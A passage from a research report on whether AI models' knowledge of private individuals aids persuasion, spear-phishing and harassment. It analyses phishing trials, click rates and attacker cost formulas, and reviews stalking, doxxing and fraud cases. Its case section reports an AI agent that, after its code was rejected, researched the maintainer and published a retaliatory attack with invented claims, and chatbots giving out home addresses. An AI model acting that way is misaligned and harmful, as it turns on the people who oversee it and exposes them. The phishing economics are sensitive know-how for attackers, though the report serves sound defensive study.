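| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Messages based on wrong facts had about half the effect of generic ones, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between messages based on wrong facts and those based on correct facts was smaller and could be due to chance. The results also varied by issue, and for digital privacy a wrong profile worked as well as a correct one.

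Caffier and colleagues tested the same problem by showing participants appeals written for people unlike them. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see one meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. These mismatched appeals reduced donations in the first study. In the second, participants donated almost the same share of the bonus after mismatched appeals (11.0%) as after generic ones (11.1%).

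Mismatching lowered ratings in both studies, but only for appeals that GPT-4.5 had written. In the second study, participants rated its mismatched appeals at 4.55 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for its generic ones. Mismatched appeals by human writers did not score significantly worse than generic ones. GPT-4.5 may have followed the profile more closely than the human writers did, which would make a mismatch easier to notice. Hackenburg and Margetts also found a sign that tailoring can be heavy-handed, since readers of correctly tailored messages were three percentage points more likely to think that an AI had written them.

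A persuader who is unsure of his facts has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Let *p* be the chance that the model's profile is right, *g* the gain from a correct profile over a generic message, and *c* the cost of a wrong one. Personalisation pays on average if *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means:

***p* > *c* ÷ (*g* + *c*)**

In Caffier and colleagues' second study, the gain from a correct profile (*g*) was 2.6% of the bonus and the loss from a wrong one (*c*) was 0.1%, so a profile would need to be right only about 4% of the time for personalisation to beat a generic appeal. If the loss were as large as the gain, the profile would have to be right more than half the time. In their first study, correct personalisation had no significant benefit and mistakes made the appeal less effective, so a generic appeal was the safer choice. A generic appeal was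 also safer on Hackenburg and Margetts' average results, where even correct facts brought no gain.

These thresholds are rough, because the estimates behind them are uncertain and the experimenters' wrong profiles were wrong in nearly every respect. A real model would more often get some facts right and others wrong. It might correctly infer that Abbott is a woman but get her politics wrong. Whether the message then helps or harms would depend on which fact it stressed.

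Chen and colleagues' preference test offers limited evidence about the facts a model remembers from training. Suggestions based on their agent's profile won 90% to 97% of the votes against suggestions based on what a model could state without search. They won by slightly less against suggestions written with no information at all, so the model's unaided knowledge seems to have been slightly less useful than no information, as one would expect if much of it was invented. With 30 volunteers, differences of 3 to 10 percentage points could easily be chance, but the result does not support the idea that a persuader would benefit from asking a model what it remembers about a private individual.

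The simple formula for filtering counts a false answer as a missing fact, so it leaves out how false answers can hurt a persuasion attempt. It therefore understates the value of a search, which can catch some false answers. Removing a private individual's details from the weights could even help a persuader slightly, if the model then answered "I don't know" instead of giving a false answer.

### Why political opinions are a weak guide to fraud

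Most of these experiments measured political attitudes, so they are weak evidence about fraud or coercion. A participant who hears an argument about immigration knows that somebody wants to influence her and usually has an opinion already, whereas a victim of fraud often doesn't realise that anybody is trying to persuade her. The man who emailed Abbott needed her to believe that he worked for the payroll provider, but he didn't need to change her views on anything.

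A campaigner uses Abbott's age or politics to choose an argument, and a generic argument may work nearly as well. But a fraudster names Abbott's employer or one of her colleagues to seem trustworthy, because a stranger would not be expected to know those names. An experiment that finds little value in demographic facts is therefore little evidence of how much a colleague's name would help a fraudster.

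Someone could use her parents' address to threaten Abbott without making any argument. None of the persuasion experiments includes a comparable threat, and an ethics committee would probably not allow a realistic one.

Average effects can also mislead. A campaign needs to move many people a little, so an average shift, such as half a point across an electorate, is a reasonable measure of its success. A fraudster can send thousands of messages and profit from a handful of replies, so he cares about the few most vulnerable recipients, not the average one. Caffier and colleagues came closest to the fraudster's situation by asking people to donate money, but the sums were a few cents of a bonus and the charities were real.

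These small effects are therefore good evidence that knowing someone's demographics does little to make a political argument more persuasive. But they shouldn't be used to estimate *g* for spear-phishing, where the outcome is a click or a payment.

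## Phishing trials on human recipients

In a phishing trial, researchers send people harmless imitation phishing emails and count how many click the link, so the results are direct evidence about *g* for spear-phishing. In the best-known trial of AI-written emails, the AI matched human experts, but because of how the experts worked, this is weak evidence that personal facts help.

### A tie at 54%

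For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. Participants gave their affiliation and field, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had tracked their clicks.

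The researchers divided the recipients at random into four groups. For two of the groups, an agent built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, then used the profile to write that person an email. In one of these two groups, the researchers could correct the profile or the wording before sending the email.

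| Email | Clicked | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing, one text for the group | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts, one text for the group | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI, one text per person | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human checks, one text per person | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The agent's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, by the researchers' own grading. In another 8% it found the right person but little information, and in 4% it described somebody else. The agent took its facts from web pages, so removing information about private individuals from the models' training data would probably have changed very little.

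The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, without researching individuals. It offered something likely to interest students and researchers in any field. Claude's emails could refer to a person's projects and interests, but they did no better. Knowing about each recipient therefore gave no measurable advantage over knowing that they belonged to a university, which an email address often reveals.

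The trial was too small to rule out a large advantage, though. With about 25 people in a group, the margin of error on a click rate near 54% is:

**1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.20, or 20 percentage points either way**

The margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 28 percentage points. The two groups could therefore have tied by chance even if researching recipients individually had raised or lowered the share who fell for the phishing email by 25 points.

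A formatting mistake makes the tie harder to interpret. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), the journal version of the study, reports that the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails accidentally extended over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. The AI's 54% looks more impressive next to that 38%, but chance could easily explain both that gap and the one between the two groups of expert emails.

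The gap between the AI emails and ordinary phishing is not due to chance, but the emails differed in much more than their use of personal facts. The ordinary email was adapted from spam about a workshop, while the others followed published advice on persuasion. The expert email, which involved no research on individuals, also beat the spam by about 42 points. To isolate the value of the profiles, the researchers would have needed to send another group emails that Claude wrote without profiles.

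Participants' explanations suggest that the profiles helped. About 40% of those who answered in the AI groups named personalisation as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the ordinary phishing group. Recipients may have trusted a well-chosen offer to the whole group as much as they trusted a personal detail, or the details may have helped and the trial was too small to show it. People's accounts of why they clicked are unreliable, and the researchers sorted the answers by discussing them, without checking whether people working separately would sort them the same way.

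The 54% is a poor estimate of how often people would click in an ordinary inbox. The participants had signed up to receive emails, which probably made them more likely to click. But only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email.

### A larger trial at a German university

Czybik and colleagues' trial, the source of the earlier figures on quick searches, gives a better estimate of *g*. It was part of a German university's phishing training. A search found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters, wrote personalised emails to 3,310 of these people. A researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write. The remaining 600, and everyone the search found nothing about, received one of two generic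 emails.

| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | With public information | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | With public information | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic | With public information | 547 | 5.9% |
| Generic | Without public information | 3,106 | 3.6% |

The paper's main claim is that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. That figure counts the hand-written emails as personalised. It also compares people with public information to a group that mostly had none, and people without public information clicked less often even on the same generic emails. Among people with public information, AI personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a factor of about 1.8. In absolute terms, *g* was about 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 7.

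Even in this comparison, some of the gain may come from the emails' subjects rather than the personal facts in them. One generic email was about a password and the other about a survey, while the personalised ones were about subjects such as conferences and collaborations. The university had also warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all of the rates.

The hand-written emails used the same kind of information and the same invented senders as the AI-written ones, but drew more than twice as many clicks. So how well the writer uses a fact seems to matter at least as much as having it. Newer and larger models would probably come closer to the human result, so 4.5 points may understate what an attacker could gain today.

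More information did not make the AI emails more effective. The researchers split people into three groups by the length of the profile the models had written about each person. The table compares the click rate for personalised emails with the combined rate for the two generic ones.

| Profile | Personalised by AI | Generic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 7.2 points |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 5.4 points |
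| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 0.9 points |

For people with long profiles, personalisation made almost no difference. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more heavily and lost the concrete details. But a median of 17% of a long profile's words reached the email, against 18% for other profiles, and that difference seems too small to halve the click rate. People with long profiles may also be senior academics who receive many unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them.

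Abbott has only one staff page, so her profile would be short. The result is bad news for her because it suggests that an attacker needs very little information, which a quick search would supply.

Knowledge in the model's weights could have helped mainly with the 48% of employees about whom the search found nothing. If the model had memorised a usable fact about 1% of them, then with *g* at 4.5 points, a perfect filter would lower the click rate across all employees by 4.5 × 0.01 × 0.48, or about 0.02 points (about two clicks in every 10,000 emails). Even 1% may be too high, because people whom a search cannot find are unlikely to appear often in training data.

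### Trials that compare writers

Most other trials compare AI with human writers and reveal little about the effect of personal facts. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding and colleagues tested GPT-4's phishing emails on 112 people. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, those emails reached click rates of up to 44%, compared with 79% for emails that humans wrote using psychological techniques. The tie at 54% a year later suggests that the best models had caught up with human writers, although the small models in the German trial were still well behind.

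*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a trial on about 9,000 employees of a large public university. Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the organisation, usually one the attacker has taken over. Czybik and colleagues report that AI-written emails could match human-written ones in this trial too. But the emails were fixed texts, not written for individual employees, so the trial cannot be used to estimate *g*.

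Heiding also worked with journalists to test nine emails written by five chatbots on 108 older volunteers in the United States, as Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* described in 2025. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, two from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude. Only about a dozen people clicked, which is too few to rank the chatbots.

The 108 people were sent only nine different texts, so nobody received an email based on research into their own life. Older people may be at risk even without such research, but the test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether personal details would have made them click more often.

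### Changing only the level of detail

The survey by Francia and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the facts, because GPT-4o wrote every email and only the information it received changed. Giving it a name and job title as well as the workplace, details a staff page might supply, raised participants' stated willingness to open the link by 4.5 points. This matches the German estimate, but this study was smaller and the increase could be due to chance.

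The most detailed emails also used a coworker's name, and how they used it may have mattered more than the name itself. Of these 358 emails, 300 came from a different named person who mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of them. The published percentages imply a rate of about 21% for the other 58, even though GPT-4o had received the same kinds of facts for those emails. GPT-4o, rather than the researchers, chose each sender, so other differences between the emails may explain part of this gap.

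Personalisation also affected what people said they would do with the email when they did not want to open the link. Reporting it as phishing fell from 37% of these responses at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while simply deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. If employees behave this way at work, a personalised attack could do more damage even without more clicks, because the security team would receive fewer warnings.

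In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 emails that a model had written from public social media posts. The more personalised an email seemed, the less suspicious participants found it (a rank correlation of −0.49, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly opposite). Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious emails and in two of the ten least suspicious. The study measured ratings rather than clicks, and an email that is convincing for some other reason may be rated both more personalised and less suspicious.

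### What cheap research changes

Personalised attacks can do more harm in total even if each email works no better than before, because automation lets an attacker send more of them. To measure the saving, Heiding and colleagues did the agent's research and writing themselves for four people. This took them about 34 minutes per person, with 23 for research and 10 for writing (figures are rounded). The agent did both for about four cents.

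At the average US wage, which the researchers put at $34.55 an hour, the 34 minutes of work for one manual email cost about $20. The same money pays for about 500 automated emails. If 54% of recipients click either way, $20 buys an average of about half a click with manual emails and 270 clicks with automated ones.

Cheap research also changes who is worth attacking. The researchers estimate the income from each target as:

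**Expected income = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money × amount gained**

Their middle estimate is 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.73. An attacker who spent $20 on research would lose money on a typical target, so he would save the effort for someone like a finance director. If research and sending together cost five cents, he would profit from targeting Abbott as well. The main effect of automation on private individuals may therefore be to make them targets.

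These amounts are rough. The $136 is an industry average, and the 2.35% chance that a click leads to money comes from legitimate marketing, since nobody has good figures for fraud. The researchers also put the cost of building the system at $16,120. On their middle estimate, an attacker in a country with average wages would recover that cost after 9,878 targets. With the German trial's click rate of 10.4%, the same calculation gives about 66,000 targets.

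Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but this depends on an odd assumption. Their model counts 30 minutes of work for every recipient of the expert email and 15 minutes for every recipient of ordinary phishing, although everyone in each group got the same text. An attacker writes such an email once, so the time spent per person is almost zero in a large campaign. The large saving therefore comes from comparing AI with researching each person by hand, rather than with sending one good email to a group. The researchers reply that an email like the experts' would probably fail with a more varied audience.

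An attacker with millions of addresses can get more clicks per dollar from generic emails than from personalised ones. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending an email costs about a cent, and Czybik and colleagues spent about three cents producing each personalised one, which brings its total to about four cents. At the German click rates for people with public information, a dollar buys 100 generic emails, which get about six clicks, or 25 personalised emails, which get fewer than three.

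The calculation changes when the number of targets is limited. Someone trying to break into a firm with 500 employees could expect about 29 clicks from generic emails and 52 from personalised ones, for an extra $15. The attacker might not need the extra clicks, since one may be enough to get into the firm's systems. But if the staff are well trained and hardly anyone clicks, $15 is a small amount to pay for a better chance of getting that one click.

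### Detection by AI

The models that write these emails can also help catch them. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rate how suspicious 381 emails were from 0 to 100, counting 50 or more as a detection. Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. It flagged all 51 AI-written emails from the trial, although 28 of the people who received them had clicked.

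GPT-4o flagged only 15% of those 51 emails, so detection depends heavily on the model. Claude did worse on everyday phishing from public collections, catching 81%. Its overall rate is higher partly because 301 of the 363 phishing emails came from the researchers' own system and the same set of instructions. A filter that detects phishing from one system may do worse on phishing from another.

The evidence on false alarms is even thinner, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. If Claude wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 18 right. A filter with that error rate would be impractical for a bookkeeper who receives 50 genuine emails a day, because it would hold back seven or eight of them.

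Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion. That clue helps against a stranger who poses as Abbott's payroll provider, but it would be missing if the attacker had taken over a colleague's account. The filter would then have to rely on the message's content, which personal details make more believable.

Conventional filters appear to offer little protection. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial spam filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949. They had exempted their server from filtering during the trial, but this test suggests that nearly all of the emails would have arrived anyway. They note that a filter could have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names once somebody had spotted the pattern, which requires some recipients to report the emails.

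Screening emails with a language model is cheap enough to be practical. Heiding and colleagues estimate that newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus would cost $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails. If clicks rarely lead to losses, GPT-5 would pay for itself once about 0.7% of incoming emails were phishing. If losses were common, the share could be much lower. This calculation leaves out the cost of blocking genuine emails. Neither research team tested whether such a filter reduces clicks in working inboxes.

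## Reported cases of harassment, doxxing and fraud

Phishing trials show what AI-written messages can achieve in experiments, but court cases and press reports show what people have done with chatbots elsewhere. These sources sometimes also show where the personal facts came from, which could be a model's weights, a search, material the offender supplied, or prior acquaintance with the victim. No one has traced true information about a private individual to a model's weights in any of the cases below.

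### Home addresses from Grok

In December 2025, journalists at the technology news site Futurism gave the free web version of xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 private individuals and asked for their addresses. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that ten answers contained the person's current home address, seven an old address and four a correct work address. About a dozen gave details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. Grok flatly refused once. It often added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses without being asked.

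Ten out of 33 is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 49%. The rate for the general public may fall outside that range, because the journalists needed people whose addresses they could check, and Dupré does not explain how they chose them.

Grok's success rate makes search a much more likely source than memory, since Luo and colleagues' largest model almost never gave the right phone number when given a person's name. Grok's answers also resembled records on people-search sites, with past addresses, relatives and people with the same name. Dupré suggests that Grok combined such databases with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the US privacy group EPIC, also links the addresses to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Nobody repeated the test with search switched off, so memory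 may have played some part.

A stalker could have searched the same databases himself. Dupré argues that these sites are crowded and hard to use, and that Grok saved the work of sorting through them. That would help someone in a hurry, but Grok would also have sent him to the wrong person about a third of the time, which puts strangers at risk. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests and cited privacy. All three could search the web by then, so the difference probably lay in the limits their developers had set on answers, not in what the models could find.

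### Stalkers who used chatbots

The Futurism test involved no actual stalker, but prosecutors have brought several cases against stalkers who used AI. In most of these cases, the offender already knew the victim.

Brett Dadig harassed 11 women in several US states between May and November 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026), he turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations online, and relied on a chatbot's advice while stalking them. Most of the women had met him at gyms, and several worked at one, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). He therefore didn't need a chatbot to find out who they were or where they worked, though the department does not explain how he found their homes.

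ChatGPT seems to have encouraged Dadig. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*, the indictment describes the chatbot as his "therapist" and "best friend" and alleges that it urged him to continue the podcast in which he threatened women. Removing private individuals from the training data would not have changed this encouragement. In October 2026, a judge sentenced Dadig to nearly four years in prison.

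James Florence's case shows how easily an observer could mistake the source of a leak, because his chatbots gave out personal details that he had supplied. Florence, who was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2025, had tormented more than a dozen women he knew. The US Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) describes how he hacked into accounts, stole photos and posted fake sexual images beside the women's names and addresses. He also set up at least three chatbots with one victim's name, picture and personal details. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and gave them information on how to find her.

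Florence himself had supplied the private woman's contact details that these chatbots disclosed, though someone who talked to one might reasonably have blamed its training. His campaign began as early as 2008, long before such chatbots existed, so much of the harm clearly did not depend on them. The chatbots let him keep recruiting strangers without having to talk to each one.

In messages to ChatGPT, a Florida man described plans to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend and gave details about tracking her schedule and location. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI in May 2026, after he had sent such messages for about two months. Detectives compared the chats with anonymous messages the woman had kept and found details that pointed to him. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. He knew her from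 their relationship, but it is not clear how he tracked her movements.

Other offenders used AI to make images:

- An Ohio case concerned former partners. The defendant pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and publishing digital forgeries, among other charges, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026).
- A Michigan man made sexual images from a woman's public photos and threatened to send them to her nearly 100,000 followers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Commerce Township Man Pleads Guilty*. With that many followers, she was not a private individual in the sense used here.
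- Prosecutors have charged a New York man with harassing a college student in Georgia over several months, as reported in WDEF's *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026). The charge is not a conviction, and the source of his information about her is not known.

Some doxxing survivors in China interviewed by Zhan, He and colleagues also traced leaks to people they knew. But prosecutions probably overrepresent offenders who know their victims. A woman threatened by an ex-boyfriend can often tell the police whom to investigate. If a stranger had learned about her from a chatbot, she might not know who he was, and the case would be less likely to reach court.

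The clearest recent fraud conviction involved a celebrity's identity. In *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*, Phillips (2026) reports that a man used AI cloning software to trick the creators of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency built around an internet joke, into a fake endorsement deal. They lost more than $250,000. The trick relied on the streamer's fame, so the case is weak evidence about what a fraudster could do to a private individual like Ruth Abbott.

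### An agent that researched its target

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched his background and published an attack on his character, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*.

The agent seems to have looked up its facts about Shambaugh in public sources. His own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes research too broad and too fast for a person to have done by hand, along with obvious factual errors that the agent made up. Some model's weights may also have contained his name, since he works on well-known software, but the agent didn't need to remember him because it came across his name when he closed its request.

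The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They claimed to have supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. The statement is unreliable, partly because nobody can verify who wrote it. It also includes the line "I did tell it what to say", which is probably missing the word "not". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that its operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI.

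The three possibilities have much the same result for the person attacked. If the agent acted alone, a private individual could become a target without a human choosing her. If the operator directed it, the case shows how little work such an attack now takes. An agent would have less material to use against Abbott than against Shambaugh, who has a blog and a public record of his code.

The agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down, and not to leak private information. A rule against leaking private information offers little protection against an attack assembled from facts that are already public, and none against invented claims.

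Press coverage of the affair added more false information. The technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article about it because the article contained quotations fabricated by AI, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

### Details that reached strangers by accident

Chatbots have also given out private details about people nobody had asked about. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that publishes AI-written summaries of news reports about AI. One entry, *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), describes a user who asked for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number.

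A model that knows nothing about a person can still lead strangers to contact them, because a phone number it makes up may belong to someone. Something similar apparently happened in China, where several chatbots, including Doubao, produced "virtual" IDs for the messaging service WeChat. According to OECD's *AI-Generated WeChat IDs Lead to Privacy Breaches and Unsolicited Contacts* (2026), some of the IDs belonged to real users, who then received friend requests from strangers.

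Such an accident is unpleasant for the account's owner, but it doesn't help an attacker reach Abbott in particular. The person who gets the calls can't tell it from a leak. In May 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers, and it covered research under way at the University of Washington Security Lab (2026). We can't tell where a chatbot got a number just because the number is correct.

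In another case, Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed one user another user's résumé during a routine task, according to the OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026). The name, phone number and work history were genuine. Kimi may have mixed up two users' sessions, or its developer may have trained it on uploaded files. Only the second would be memorisation, and filtering web pages would not have prevented either.

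Leaked conversations can expose far more than one wrong answer. Mireshghallah and Li list more than 370,000 Grok conversations that became visible through public links, and over 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details that appeared on criminal markets. If Abbott's login were among them, a fraudster could read what she had told ChatGPT about her employer without needing the model to disclose anything.

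### Students in university articles

People can react strongly when others find information about them, even if it was already public. A Chinese student complained on the social network Xiaohongshu that universities publish promotional articles with students' names, photos, years, subjects and classes. Hardly anyone reads these articles when they come out, but searching WeChat for a name and a region was usually enough to find a particular student. The student had objected to appearing in the articles, without success.

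By June 2025, the post had more than 13,000 likes. Chen and colleagues used language models to sort its 2,159 comments by theme, and two researchers checked a tenth of them by hand. The most common reaction was helplessness. Some commenters reported harassment or anxiety, and many had tried to look up themselves or other people, so the complaint itself prompted more searching. A minority called the tools convenient. Most of the demands were for the universities and search platforms to get consent.

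Chen and colleagues present this as a case of language models compiling personal information, but the post they quote mentions WeChat's search, not AI. Some commenters named AI tools such as DeepSeek and Doubao. In the paper's review of platforms, WeChat's AI features did not output personal information, but the AI search on Weibo, another Chinese social network, did. An ordinary search engine may therefore be responsible for most of what the student complained about. Chen and colleagues also note that a single post does not represent public opinion.

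The case still shows why "it was already public" is a poor answer to the people affected. The student had not wanted to appear in the articles and was extremely uncomfortable to discover how easily a search could find them.

### Invented crimes mixed with true details

A model's false statements can hurt someone even when nobody is trying to harm them. In August 2024, a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen is not a public figure and has never been accused of a crime.

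The privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. It noted that the false story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and came close to the real age gap between two of them. Such true details make a false story more believable to the people who could harm him most, such as neighbours and employers. Holmen told the BBC that his greatest fear was that somebody would read the answer and believe it.

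It is tempting to conclude that ChatGPT had stored facts about his family, but coincidence is possible. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a one in ten chance of guessing a Norwegian man's home town from his name. Suppose also that one such man in six has three children, and that one family of three in eight has only boys. If the model's guesses matched a man's life only by chance, all three details would be right about this often:

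**1/10 × 1/6 × 1/8 = 1/480**

That makes a match unlikely for any one person. But if 100,000 people asked about themselves, about 200 would get a match, and they would be far more likely to complain than people whose answers were entirely wrong. The close age gap makes chance a less likely explanation for Holmen's case, though nobody can say how much less likely without knowing how many people have asked.

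The conversation itself is another possible source. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb acknowledges that Holmen's several searches that day, including one for his brother, could have influenced the answer. The searches produced several different stories, all wrong. A model with a stable memory of the family would probably have given more consistent answers. Noyb also told the BBC that OpenAI does not respond to requests for access to personal data, so noyb could not find out what the system held.

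OpenAI first sent Holmen what noyb calls a "template-answer". It later told the BBC that it was reviewing the complaint, and that the false story came from a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved by adding web search. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer gave the story by then, and that noyb attributed the change to ChatGPT's internet access. Search may therefore protect private individuals from false claims, even though it also makes true facts about them easier to find. But search does not correct the model's weights, so the story could return if somebody ran the same model without it.

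Filtering training data might not have prevented the story either. Even without any training data about Holmen, ChatGPT could still have invented a life for him, just as models invent employers for people they have no information about. Other false stories come from real text. The heise article describes a chatbot that presented a former court reporter as a criminal, apparently because his name appeared beside the crimes he had covered. Deleting his articles might have prevented that error, but it would also have removed the true information about his career.

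Noyb wants regulators to make OpenAI delete the false output, adjust the model to give accurate answers about Holmen, and pay a fine. Noyb had argued that Norway could decide the case itself because OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over ChatGPT, but the Irish regulator became the lead authority. In November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, with the last recorded update from June 2025.

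### Where the facts came from

The table sets out what the AI did in each case and where the personal facts came from, as far as anyone knows.

| Case | What the AI did | Source of the personal facts |
|---|---|---|
| Futurism's test of Grok | Gave out addresses | Probably search |
| Dadig | Offered encouragement and advice | Mostly acquaintance; home addresses not known |
| Florence | Altered images and directed strangers to a victim | Acquaintance, hacked accounts and details he typed in |
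| Florida ex-girlfriend | Received messages about his plans | Acquaintance; method of tracking not known |
| Ohio former partners | Made images | Acquaintance |
| Michigan woman | Made images | Public photos |
| Georgia student (charge only) | Allegedly made images | Not known |
| Memecoin fraud | Imitated a streamer | Not known |
| Shambaugh | Researched and wrote an attack | Search, with invented details |
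| Train company enquiry | Gave a private number | Not known |
| WeChat IDs | Made up IDs | Apparently chance |
| Kimi résumé | Showed it to another user | Another user's data; route not known |
| Chinese students | Unclear | University articles, through search |
| Holmen | Invented crimes | Not known |

Memorisation is the hardest source to document, so the absence of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it looks. A search can leave links to web pages, and an offender's files may still be on his computer, but when a model states a fact from its weights, the answer may be the only record. Some of the cases marked "not known" could therefore involve memorised facts.

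### Why the number of cases says little about risk

Nobody knows how many people have tried to use a chatbot for stalking or fraud, or how often it gave them something useful, so the few reported cases don't give a rate. As chatbots become more common, more stalkers will use them, even if chatbots make no difference to the stalking. Dadig's use of a chatbot therefore doesn't show how dangerous chatbots are.

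Public databases of AI incidents mix very different events. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classes Grok's disclosure of addresses as harm that has already happened, although the journalists' test involved no known stalker. Dadig's case, with 11 victims, is also a single entry, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506* (2026). That entry is dated 30 May 2026, nearly six months after his indictment, so a rise in entries in a given month may reflect when editors added them rather than when the harm occurred.

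News coverage is also selective, because reporters are more likely to write about a chatbot that accuses a father of murder than about one that gives a scammer the name of a payroll company. Many fraud victims never learn how the sender chose the details in an email. If Abbott deleted the message without replying, there would be no report.

AI companies could provide better evidence. The Florida case shows that OpenAI can connect a user's chats to a real threat, and a provider's records could also show whether a chatbot searched the web before giving out an address. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing, and a person who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with any provider.

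## Removing personal data from models, and how well it works

Developers and regulators want to keep facts about private individuals out of models, although none of the reported cases shows a chatbot giving out a true fact of this kind that demonstrably came from its weights. Before training, a developer can mask personal data and delete repeated passages. During training, it can limit how much any one passage changes the weights. Afterwards, it can alter the model or block some of its answers. All of these measures lower *w* in the formula for the benefit of filtering, *g* × *w* × (1 − *r*), where *w* is the chance that the model supplies a usable fact without searching.

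### Filtering and masking

Most filters for personal data in training text look for the format of a detail, which is quick to check. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes a typical filter that replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with neutral markers. That list leaves out phone numbers, street addresses and names.

Phone numbers are hard to filter because many ten-digit strings are something else. In addition to matching a basic pattern, the filter that Subramani and colleagues built rejects area codes that don't exist, obvious placeholders such as 123-456-7890, and digits that appear near signs of a part number or a book's ISBN. Even so, their hand checks imply that only about 278,000 of the 1.28 million strings it flagged as US phone numbers in the Pile were genuine, or 22%. For email addresses, the share was 77%.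 The number 2147483647, which is common in computer code, can fool such a filter because it begins with the area code for Dallas. Masking it would damage the code without protecting anyone. The researchers checked only the strings their filter had flagged, so their test does not show how many real phone numbers it missed.

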